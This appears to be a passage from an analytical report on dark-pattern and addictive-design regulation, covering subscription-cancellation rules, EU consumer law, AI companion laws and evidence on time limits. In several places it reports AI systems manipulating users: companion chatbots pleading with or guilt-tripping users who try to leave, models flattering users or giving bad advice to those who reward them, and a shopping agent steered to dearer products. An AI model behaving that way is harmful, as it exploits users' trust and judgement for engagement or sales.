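In October 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to extend its Negative Option Rule to all subscriptions, whether sold online, by phone or on paper. The amended rule, known as "click-to-cancel", prohibited misrepresenting material facts and required clear disclosure, explicit consent and a simple way to stop all charges immediately (FTC, 2024). Cancelling had to be at least as easy as signing up.

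Under that test, an inspector could have settled the case of the cancellation maze at once by signing up, trying to cancel and comparing the two. The test also used the firm's own incentives, because a seller who wanted quick sign-ups would have had to make cancelling quick too.

The rule's main cancellation and consent requirements never took effect. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, six days before firms had to comply. *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* explains that the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of a proposed amendment's costs, benefits and alternatives if it expects the amendment to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The agency skipped the analysis because it had estimated a smaller effect.

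An administrative judge who heard evidence on costs had disagreed. The FTC believed that 106,000 businesses sold subscriptions of this kind. At the lowest hourly rates for the lawyers and web developers they would need, total costs would pass $100 million unless each business used fewer than 23 hours of their time:

$100 million ÷ (106,000 × 23 hours) ≈ $41 an hour

The judge found 23 hours unrealistically low. Costs could be lower if nearly all businesses already complied, but the FTC had justified the rule by saying abuses were widespread. The agency then published a final analysis with the finished rule, too late for anyone to comment on the alternatives before it chose among them.

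The appeals court vacated the FTC's click-to-cancel rule on procedural grounds, without finding that easy cancellation was a bad idea or beyond the FTC's powers. Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025) quotes the judges as saying that they did not endorse unfair subscription practices but that the procedural faults were "fatal". Industry groups had also argued that the rule was too general and that the FTC hadn't shown such abuses to be common across the whole economy. The court didn't rule on those arguments, so the groups could raise them against a new rule.

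The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 13 March 2026 with a call for evidence, which closed a month later. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the 2024 rule. The agency asked how long cancelling takes, including for the slowest quarter of customers, and how much people spend after trying to cancel. Good answers would help it meet both the court's objection and the industry's. The FTC does not appear to have proposed a new rule yet. It would still have to publish a proposal, analyse it and offer a hearing. The previous attempt took five years from the first notice to the final vote.

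Cities and states can act in the meantime. New York City's rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). A national seller could give New Yorkers a separate cancellation page or change the page for everyone. Its choice would be evidence of how much it earns from making cancellation difficult.

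### European law and the gap in Article 25

The main European law on dark patterns, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, is broad. When a company makes a subscription hard to cancel, a regulator has to work through more steps under the directive than under the US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). Lechevalier describes European law on dark patterns as relatively precise and American lawmakers as more restrained, but this is only partly right for such cases.

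The directive blacklists some practices as always unfair. One is falsely claiming that an offer is about to expire, so a regulator could act against JustFab's timer without proving that it changed what anyone bought. The list does not cover the cancellation of ordinary subscriptions.

The regulator could instead call the maze an aggressive practice. The directive lists an "onerous or disproportionate" barrier to ending a contract as one factor, and the maze fits that description well. But the regulator must also show that the barrier significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and that it leads or is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise make. Staying subscribed counts as such a decision. An A/B test like the film service's would be excellent evidence if the regulator could obtain it.

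The directive has had some effect on hard-to-navigate cancellation processes. After consumer groups complained and the European Commission intervened, Amazon agreed to let European customers cancel Prime in two clicks from July 2022. The FTC was still investigating Amazon's American cancellation process at the time.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a newer EU law, forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise distorts their decisions. The Commission may issue guidance on how this applies to services that are harder to leave than to join. But the article excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The directive covers cancellation processes that make it hard for paying consumers to leave, so Article 25 doesn't apply to them. The film service would be outside the article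 anyway, because it shows its own films and doesn't publish material from users.

The article still applies to some practices. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that the boundary with the older directive is unclear, which makes enforcement harder. They also object that both laws deal with single decisions, while an app can wear a user down over months without any one screen a regulator could point to. They want the proposed Digital Fairness Act to cover such designs.

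### Britain, India and South Korea

Britain replaced its version of the directive with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The tests for misleading and aggressive practices are similar, but since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a firm has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Before that, it had to go to court. It opened its first eight cases under these powers in November 2025, against firms including ticket sellers, driving schools and furniture shops. The suspected practices included adding fees late in a purchase and misleading time limits.

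The Act also contains rules for subscriptions. Sellers must send reminders before certain payments, give customers a period to change their minds, and require only the steps reasonably necessary to cancel. The maze's three offers and telephone call would be hard to defend under that wording. However, the government postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

India and South Korea name the dark patterns they ban. India's 2023 guidelines list 13, including the "subscription trap", which covers hiding the cancellation option or making it complicated to cancel. In 2025, the consumer regulator told online platforms to audit themselves, and 26 declared that they had no dark patterns left. These declarations are weak evidence because each firm was judging its own pages. The regulator has also fined FirstCry, a large retailer of baby products, for describing prices as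 inclusive of tax and then adding tax at checkout, but the fine was 200,000 rupees, a trivial sum for a company of that size.

South Korea amended its e-commerce law to ban six types of dark pattern from February 2025, including obstruction of cancellation. A list makes it clear to designers what to avoid, but it may also encourage them to invent variants it doesn't cover, which is a reason to keep a general test as well.

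### What happened when the rules changed

Air fares provide one of the better tests of a pricing rule. Until January 2012, US airlines could advertise fares without government taxes and list the taxes separately. The Department of Transportation then made them advertise the full price. *Hidden Baggage* (Bradley and Feldman, 2020) used differences in tax between routes to test the effect of this change. If two routes each had a fare of $400 before tax, and the tax was $20 on one and $100 on the other, both could be advertised at $400 under the old rule, but they would be advertised at $420 and $500 under the new one. Travellers who had always allowed for tax would have no reason to behave differently after the change.

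After the 2012 rule, passenger numbers and airlines' ticket revenue fell on more heavily taxed routes relative to other routes, and airlines absorbed more of the tax themselves. The government didn't randomise the rule, so something else affecting heavily taxed routes that year could have contributed. But the result agrees with StubHub's randomised experiment, and it covers a whole industry. It doesn't show what would happen with optional charges such as baggage fees, which stayed out of the advertised fare.

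Germany has required a cancellation button since July 2022. Sellers who offer subscriptions online must provide a clearly labelled button that leads to a page where the customer can confirm the cancellation. If the button is missing, the customer can end the contract at any time without notice. This penalty is well designed because a firm that hides the button can no longer hold the customer to the contract, and no regulator has to act first, but it works only for customers who know about it.

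Compliance was patchy at first. German consumer organisations checked hundreds of websites in the months after the rule took effect, found that many had no button or had placed it badly, and sent more than a hundred formal warnings. These checks show whether a button exists, but to learn whether the rule saves people money, researchers would need data on how many inactive subscribers cancelled once they had a button.

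Cookie banners show how poorly websites can comply with consent rules when few authorities enforce them. Since 2018, the GDPR has required that consent be a free and active choice, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Nouwens and colleagues, whose field experiment is described above, also examined 680 British websites that used the most popular ready-made banners. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions that the researchers drew from European law, such as making tracking as easy to reject as to accept.

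The design of a consent banner largely determines whether people agree to tracking. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) showed different notices to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% would agree to all third-party tracking if every box were unticked by default. Some visitors probably ignored the notice, so the figure doesn't measure how many people object to tracking. But it does mean that high consent rates elsewhere are poor evidence that people actually agreed to it.

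The GDPR still had some effect on tracking. Aridor, Che and Salz compared travel websites that were and weren't subject to the law in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*. The number of visitors that an analytics company could observe fell by about 12.5% after the law took effect. The remaining visitors became easier to track over time, which could partly offset advertisers' loss.

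Large fines on prominent firms seem to have done more to improve cookie banners. In January 2022, France's privacy regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies in one click but needed several to refuse. Google began to introduce a "reject all" button in Europe that April. The regulator only had to count clicks, and inspectors could do the same for subscriptions under a rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up.

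### Whether disclosure can be enough

Disclosure rules appeal to regulators because they leave the choice with the customer and regulators usually have the power to impose them. In August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on personalised prices, which a shop sets by estimating how much each customer will pay. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Ferguson said the agency couldn't ban the practice in all circumstances. Under the proposal, shops would instead have to disclose clearly that they personalise prices and what types of data they use.

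A shopper who reads that her browsing history affected the price still doesn't know whether she is paying more than other shoppers. To find out, she would have to check from another device or account. A notice that showed the usual price next to hers would be more useful because, like the air fare rule that worked, it would change the figures she was comparing.

The US CARD Act of 2009 made it possible to compare disclosure with a direct limit, because it restricted certain credit card fees and also required bills to show how much a customer would save by paying off the debt in three years. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal et al., 2015) compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act didn't cover, and estimated that the fee limits saved consumers $11.9 billion a year. The new figures on bills slightly increased the share of people paying the three-year amount,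 but the study found no change in overall payments.

They also found no sign that banks had raised interest charges to make up for the lost fees. Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example implies that banning a hidden charge would push up the headline price, but the study detected no such effect in this market. A fee limit can therefore help customers even when firms are free to change their other prices.

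When a subscription is hard to cancel, disclosing this mainly helps the customers who need it least. Sophisticated customers who read that they must cancel by phone may decide not to join, while naive customers may sign up anyway because they overestimate how likely they are to call. Making cancellation easy protects both groups and costs little to a firm whose customers want to stay. Disclosure is still useful at sign-up, because people who don't know they have subscribed won't know to cancel.

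### The average consumer or the one a firm targets

Courts applying European law usually judge a practice by how it would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This standard means that honest sellers don't have to anticipate every misreading, and judges can decide cases without a survey. But few people fit this description for long. Bogliacino and colleagues made some participants wait, to imitate this consumer, but even these participants often chose against their own stated preferences. In 2024, in a case about the lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions too.

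Both legal systems make exceptions for targeted groups. Under the American test, a practice aimed at a group is judged from that group's viewpoint. The European directive also protects a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on its members. These exceptions suit advertisements aimed at children or people with a particular illness.

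The tests based on the average consumer and on vulnerable groups suit personalised software less well. The model that Williams and colleagues trained gave bad advice only to the few simulated users who rewarded it. A firm could have such a model without anyone there having chosen those users or knowing what they have in common. The average consumer would notice nothing wrong, and a court might struggle to find a "clearly identifiable" group.

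Albert and colleagues would deal with this by treating vulnerability as something that digital services create. In their view, anyone can be vulnerable to a firm that holds far more information and controls the interface, and the law should forbid firms from exploiting that position. They would also reverse the burden of proof, so that traders have to show that their designs don't exploit it.

The evidence partly supports them, because no group in the American and British experiments was immune to dark patterns. But a general duty not to exploit vulnerability would be hard to apply to a design that helps most customers and harms a few, and the transaction test has not yet been applied to such a design. Fully reversing the burden of proof would also require firms to prove a negative, which would be hardest for small shops that have never run an experiment.

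A narrower version seems more workable. Albert and colleagues quote an earlier proposal that would require a trader to explain itself and disclose evidence once there was some sign of an unfair practice. For the film service, a regulator who found the maze could demand the A/B test and its results by type of customer. The firm would already have figures showing whether the longer route kept mainly people who had stopped watching films.

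## Rules on addictive design and AI companions

Consumer law usually judges a single decision, such as buying something or giving up an attempt to cancel. A teenager who scrolls until two in the morning may never make a decision that a court could examine, and someone who keeps chatting because of a chatbot's pleading messages may pay nothing extra. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for such cases. Some are in force, but the two most ambitious, the EU's Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act, are still proposals.

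### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A manipulative technique breaks the ban only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Distorting behaviour can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator doesn't need to prove that the company intended it.

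The harm threshold probably excludes most of the effects researchers have measured in experiments, such as an extra minute spent with an AI companion or the sale of a cheap sponsored novel. A companion that threatens suicide when a user tries to leave could plausibly cross it.

It is harder to say whether small losses spread over many people count as significant harm. A shopping assistant that costs ten million customers €5 each causes €50 million in total losses, but no single customer loses much. Article 5 also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add the losses up. The firm would reply that many trivial losses don't add up to significant harm.

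### Systemic risks and the case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. A regulator can therefore act against a platform for handling a risk badly, without having to identify a user who made a bad decision.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached these duties through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised feed. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders, and that parents needed time and skill to set up parental controls. It suggested phasing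 out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommendation system. TikTok rejected the findings as false.

Preliminary findings are accusations to which the company can respond, and they don't establish that these features harmed anyone. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) notes that in early November 2026 the Commission again criticised TikTok's recommendations as harmful. The case will test whether night-time use and frequent opening are good enough evidence of compulsion. A platform already records both, so it can't easily claim that it couldn't monitor the risk. But a user who opens an app forty times a day may be replying to friends rather than acting compulsively.

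The systemic-risk duties don't reach most companion apps, which have far fewer than 45 million European users.

### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during continued use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

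California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. It also requires a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and a notice that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

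An early draft of the California bill would also have required operators to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement, so neither state directly limits the techniques a companion uses to keep people talking. The companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit sent users pleading messages after four exchanges, long before a three-hour reminder would appear.

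Telling people they are talking to software may also do little to reduce its influence, as Cheng and colleagues found with flattery. The suicide procedures could matter far more, because they apply to rare conversations in which a bad reply could contribute to a death.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions, and either may change the proposal. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. The Commission's explanatory memorandum says the change would replace 27 national versions of the directive and allow central enforcement in some cases.

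Article 10 would prohibit all traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but without its exclusions. The film service, which Article 25 doesn't cover, would have to comply, as would a small companion app based outside Europe if it targeted European consumers.

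A blacklist would ban certain designs without requiring proof of their effect on customers. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that it has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. These dark patterns include creating a false impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as a mistake, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. The last resembles the grey reject button that worked so well in the BeanStocks experiment. The evidence against false scarcity is weaker, but a seller has no good reason to lie about stock.

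The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by the legislature. This would help it keep up with designs that firms invent to avoid the list. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) want that power to cover the whole blacklist, because new unfair practices also appear offline. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, because it would govern shops and doorstep sellers as well as websites. The blog raises a constitutional difficulty, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council, and a new outright ban might count as one.

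The Commission could also fine firms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread breaches. For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $12 billion. Fines from national authorities would have lower maximums, based on turnover in the countries concerned. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes the 6% fines to a separate enforcement reform. That reform would give the Commission its investigative powers, and the Act would supply rules it could enforce directly.

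*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement by the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the Act duplicates existing law. The Act does repeat existing bans, and a platform could face two sets of rules and regulators for the same screen. But much of the overlap arises because the Act extends existing rules to firms they don't currently cover. In *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of researchers' reactions, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues generally see the Act as an important update if regulators enforce it consistently.

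### When staying on an app counts as a decision

The 2005 directive deals with "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something or end a contract. Article 3(3) of the proposal would state that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues say this confirms an interpretation that has developed under the directive, so it may not change the law. The provision would still make it easier to bring a case about engagement when no money changes hands.

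Suppose a companion app tells a departing user that it can't bear to be alone, and she stays. Under Article 3(3), a regulator could treat her staying as the decision the app distorted. An experiment like the one with Jessie would then be relevant evidence. The regulator would still have to show that the plea was manipulative and the distortion material. A few extra seconds in the app might not be material, but staying after the same plea every evening for a year might be.

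The proposal would also reword the test for vulnerable consumers. Besides age, disability and credulity, it would include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. She argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how a person responds to pressure. Courts would have to decide whether ordinary loneliness is grave enough, which matters a great deal for companion apps.

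### The right to switch off addictive features

Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It covers infinite scroll, autoplay, streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and certain AI interactions, which could include a chatbot's simulation of a relationship. Adults would be able to turn off these features, which could be on by default. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

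The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is stricter. The table compares the two proposals' main protections for minors and adults.

| Practice | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll, autoplay and streaks | Banned | Allowed, with an off switch |
| AI that simulates a relationship | Providers must avoid features likely to create emotional dependence | Off switch for certain AI interactions |
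| Adverts based on profiling | Banned if the trader is reasonably certain of the user's age | Banned only if they use sensitive data, such as health data |
| Prices based on profiling | Banned if likely to cause harm and the trader is reasonably certain of the user's age | Banned on similar terms for vulnerable adults |

Ströbele Romero reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the difference by saying that many adults like some of these features. Her example was a streak that encourages people to exercise or learn a language. She also said the switch must be "very visible". *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, had warned that intrusive rules could remove benefits for people who use such features responsibly and push vulnerable users towards less safe, unregulated services.

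Domínguez de Olazábal replies that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from designs that firms test and profit from. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted the features to be opt-in. That figure excludes respondents who opposed any action, and participation was voluntary, so it doesn't measure public opinion.

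Experiments give her objection stronger support. People used time limits when researchers guided them through the settings, but many keep the default, as with cookie notices. An off switch in a settings menu would therefore help far fewer people than want to cut down.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears that the off switch will become another "stupid cookie banner". Firms would have an incentive to make it one because their revenue would still depend on screen time. Albert and colleagues trace addictive design to that business model. The proposal would forbid firms from using interface design to undermine the new duties. This would make a misleading switch unlawful, but an annoying one might be harder to challenge.

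Requiring users to choose once, when they open an account, would avoid both problems. The app would ask whether they wanted autoplay, give both answers equal prominence and remember the reply. People who like streaks could keep them, and nobody would have to search for the setting. The choice would do less for a student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there, since turning off her own autoplay doesn't change what they do.

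### AI agents that make contracts

The Act would already require an active choice for AI agents that buy things. Dolejš explains that the rules would cover software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. On first use, a consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- approve every contract
- approve only certain contracts, for instance those above a maximum price
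- let the agent make contracts without approval.

She could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to state the price and the seller's identity, among other details.

Asking users to approve each purchase protects them from unexpected ones, but it does less about biased advice. If a seller's wording led the agent to choose more expensive headphones, as it did with GPT-4o, the user would see the price but not the cheaper equivalent the agent had passed over. An approval screen that showed the best cheaper alternative would give the user a reason to question the choice.

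The legal scholar Christoph Busch calls these rules the most innovative part of the proposal, and says a duty to inform users should keep agents from becoming "double agents". He isn't a neutral judge, because the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work. Disclosure would help if it revealed who paid the agent and whether the payment depended on what it recommended. But warnings and labels had little effect in the bookshop experiment, so disclosure alone is unlikely to remove the bias.

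### Emotional dependence and the KIDS Act

The proposed KIDS Act would apply to companions and general chatbots that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the central duty as avoiding features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to monitor them afterwards. Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch such chatbots on automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them.

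Roeingh observes that the proposal doesn't ban attachment, and that the boundary between attachment and dependence is unclear. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed her and promise always to be there. None of this is obviously harmful. Over months, the same replies might lead her to confide in the chatbot instead of her friends, but they might also help her through a difficult term at school.

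Chatbots would by default be unable to reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without this exception, a chatbot that lost access to a child's earlier messages about suicidal thoughts could miss a warning the next day. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a user profile made models more likely to agree inappropriately, which is some evidence for the general rule. But the rule would also prevent homework helpers from retaining by default the information that a pupil struggles with fractions.

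Roeingh also sees a gap because the proposal doesn't expressly mention training, where rewards for pleasing users can produce warm, agreeable replies. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because providers would have to avoid any behaviour likely to create dependence, even if they didn't intend it. But regulators who saw only the finished product would struggle to tell a firm which reward to change.

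### How a provider could test for dependence

Before release, a provider could test a chatbot without involving children by simulating several weeks of conversations with its memory switched on. The provider could count how often the chatbot acts upset when the user leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or discourages contact with other people. This test would catch the worst behaviour, but it couldn't show whether real people became dependent, because a simulated user has no real friendships that could suffer.

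To learn whether an affectionate chatbot makes users dependent or only attached, its provider could randomly give volunteers an affectionate or a plain version for three months. It would measure loneliness and time with other people, as the OpenAI and MIT trial did, and ask participants in advance how much they wanted to use the chatbot. It could then suspend access for a week. A participant who missed the chatbot but slept, studied and saw friends as usual would be attached. One who couldn't do those things without it, or who repeatedly used it far more than she had planned, would be better described as dependent.

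The trial would have to be large, because dependence may affect only a few users. Suppose a share *p*₁ of people become dependent on the plain version and *p*₂ on the affectionate one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If the shares are 5% and 7%, *n* is about 2,200, so the trial needs 4,400 people to complete it, more than four times as many as in the OpenAI and MIT trial. A small provider would struggle to recruit that many and might have to rely on a shared study of common features, such as memory or pleas for users to stay.

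Testing on children raises a further problem, since a provider should not try to make a ten-year-old dependent to measure dependence. The provider could start with adults, then release the plain version to teenagers and add one feature at a time, stopping if problems increased. But results for adults might not apply to teenagers, and a 17-year-old may respond quite differently from a ten-year-old.

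### What the €13.7 billion estimate measures

The Commission says the Digital Fairness Act and the enforcement reform could together save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 per person in the EU, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). That figure includes the value of lost time. It is therefore not comparable with the estimate in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the consumer group BEUC, that unfair online practices cause at least €7.9 billion a year in financial harm.

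The value of lost time depends on the price put on an hour, which economists often set at a wage or a fraction of one. This is reasonable for time spent looking for a cancel button, which nobody enjoys. But it exaggerates the loss from scrolling, because users get something out of the hour even if they would have preferred to do something else.

Allcott and colleagues' estimates show how much the method matters. In their model, temptation makes an hour on an app seem worth about $1.09 more than it really is. The first extra minute is therefore almost worth the time, while the last falls short by $1.09 an hour, for an average loss of about 55 cents. The time limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 8.5 hours over three weeks:

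8.5 hours × $0.55 ≈ $4.70

8.5 hours × $20 = $170

The first result is close to their own estimate of the loss. The second, which uses an illustrative wage, is 36 times as large. An impact assessment that valued leisure time at a wage could therefore make almost any limit on scrolling look worthwhile.

In its 2024 review of consumer law, the Commission estimated that complying with the existing rules cost firms no more than €737 million a year. The new duties would add to that cost, and much of the extra expense would come early, because firms would have only 12 months after the Act entered into force to redesign their interfaces. Consumers' savings would still exceed the additional cost unless it was more than 18 times the €737 million estimate.

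That comparison favours the proposal too much, because part of what consumers save is revenue that firms lose. When a forgetful subscriber cancels, for example, most of her gain is the seller's loss. The case for the rule is still good, since she didn't want the service. But society gains less than she does, mainly through time saved and through firms having more reason to compete on quality.

### Whether the features are addictive

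The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the whole category of addictive design. ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows such design features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

ITIF is right that the word "addictive" suggests more than the evidence supports. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. The experiments do not isolate how much infinite scroll or autoplay contributes to overuse. Lawmakers who describe every long session as addiction would also mislead people about the small average effects on well-being.

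However, a consumer law doesn't need a clinical diagnosis. Someone who keeps paying for a forgotten subscription isn't ill, but the law can still require companies to make cancelling easy. The experiments on time limits measured whether people used their phones more than they wanted to, and most did. By that standard, a gripping novel is a problem only if readers regularly wish they had stopped. Even then, a novel doesn't measure how long each reader stays and adjust its next page in response.

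The evidence therefore supports giving people control over these features more than banning them for everyone. A regulator who wanted to go further could require large platforms to run randomised trials of each feature. If people without autoplay were glad to spend less time on the app, the case for turning it off by default would be much stronger.

### What legal time limits have achieved

Some governments have directly limited how long people can use a product. In November 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. Individual accounts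 were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week after the rule as before it.

The data didn't identify players' ages, so an increase in heavy play among adults could have hidden a fall among minors. For example, if minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule halved heavy play among them, the overall number should have fallen by a tenth, but adults playing more that winter could have offset that. The study had no similar country without the rule for comparison. It also defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week, so it could have missed children who cut down from two hours to one. The study doesn't cover the much stricter limit China introduced in 2021.

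South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6am from 2011 until the start of 2022. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) found no lasting reduction in teenagers' internet use after the ban. Mobile games were exempt, so teenagers could play on their phones instead. This is the substitution Meta warned about, and it supports limits that cover several services.

A time limit that users can dismiss reduces their use very little. TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. NPR reported in 2024, from company documents in a Kentucky lawsuit, that the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The locks in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had a much larger effect, but those participants were adults who had set the limits themselves.

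Meta's settlement with the American states is stricter than TikTok's tool because only a parent can lift the two-hour limit. It also covers everyone under 18 in a state, so it could help with the collective trap that keeps students on apps they wish did not exist. In the digital-curfew model, a limit on all users also gives platforms less reason to add addictive features. But teenagers can still open accounts with a false age or borrow an adult's. If researchers counted only minutes on teenagers' registered accounts, this evasion would look like success, so they would have to measure use on the phones themselves.
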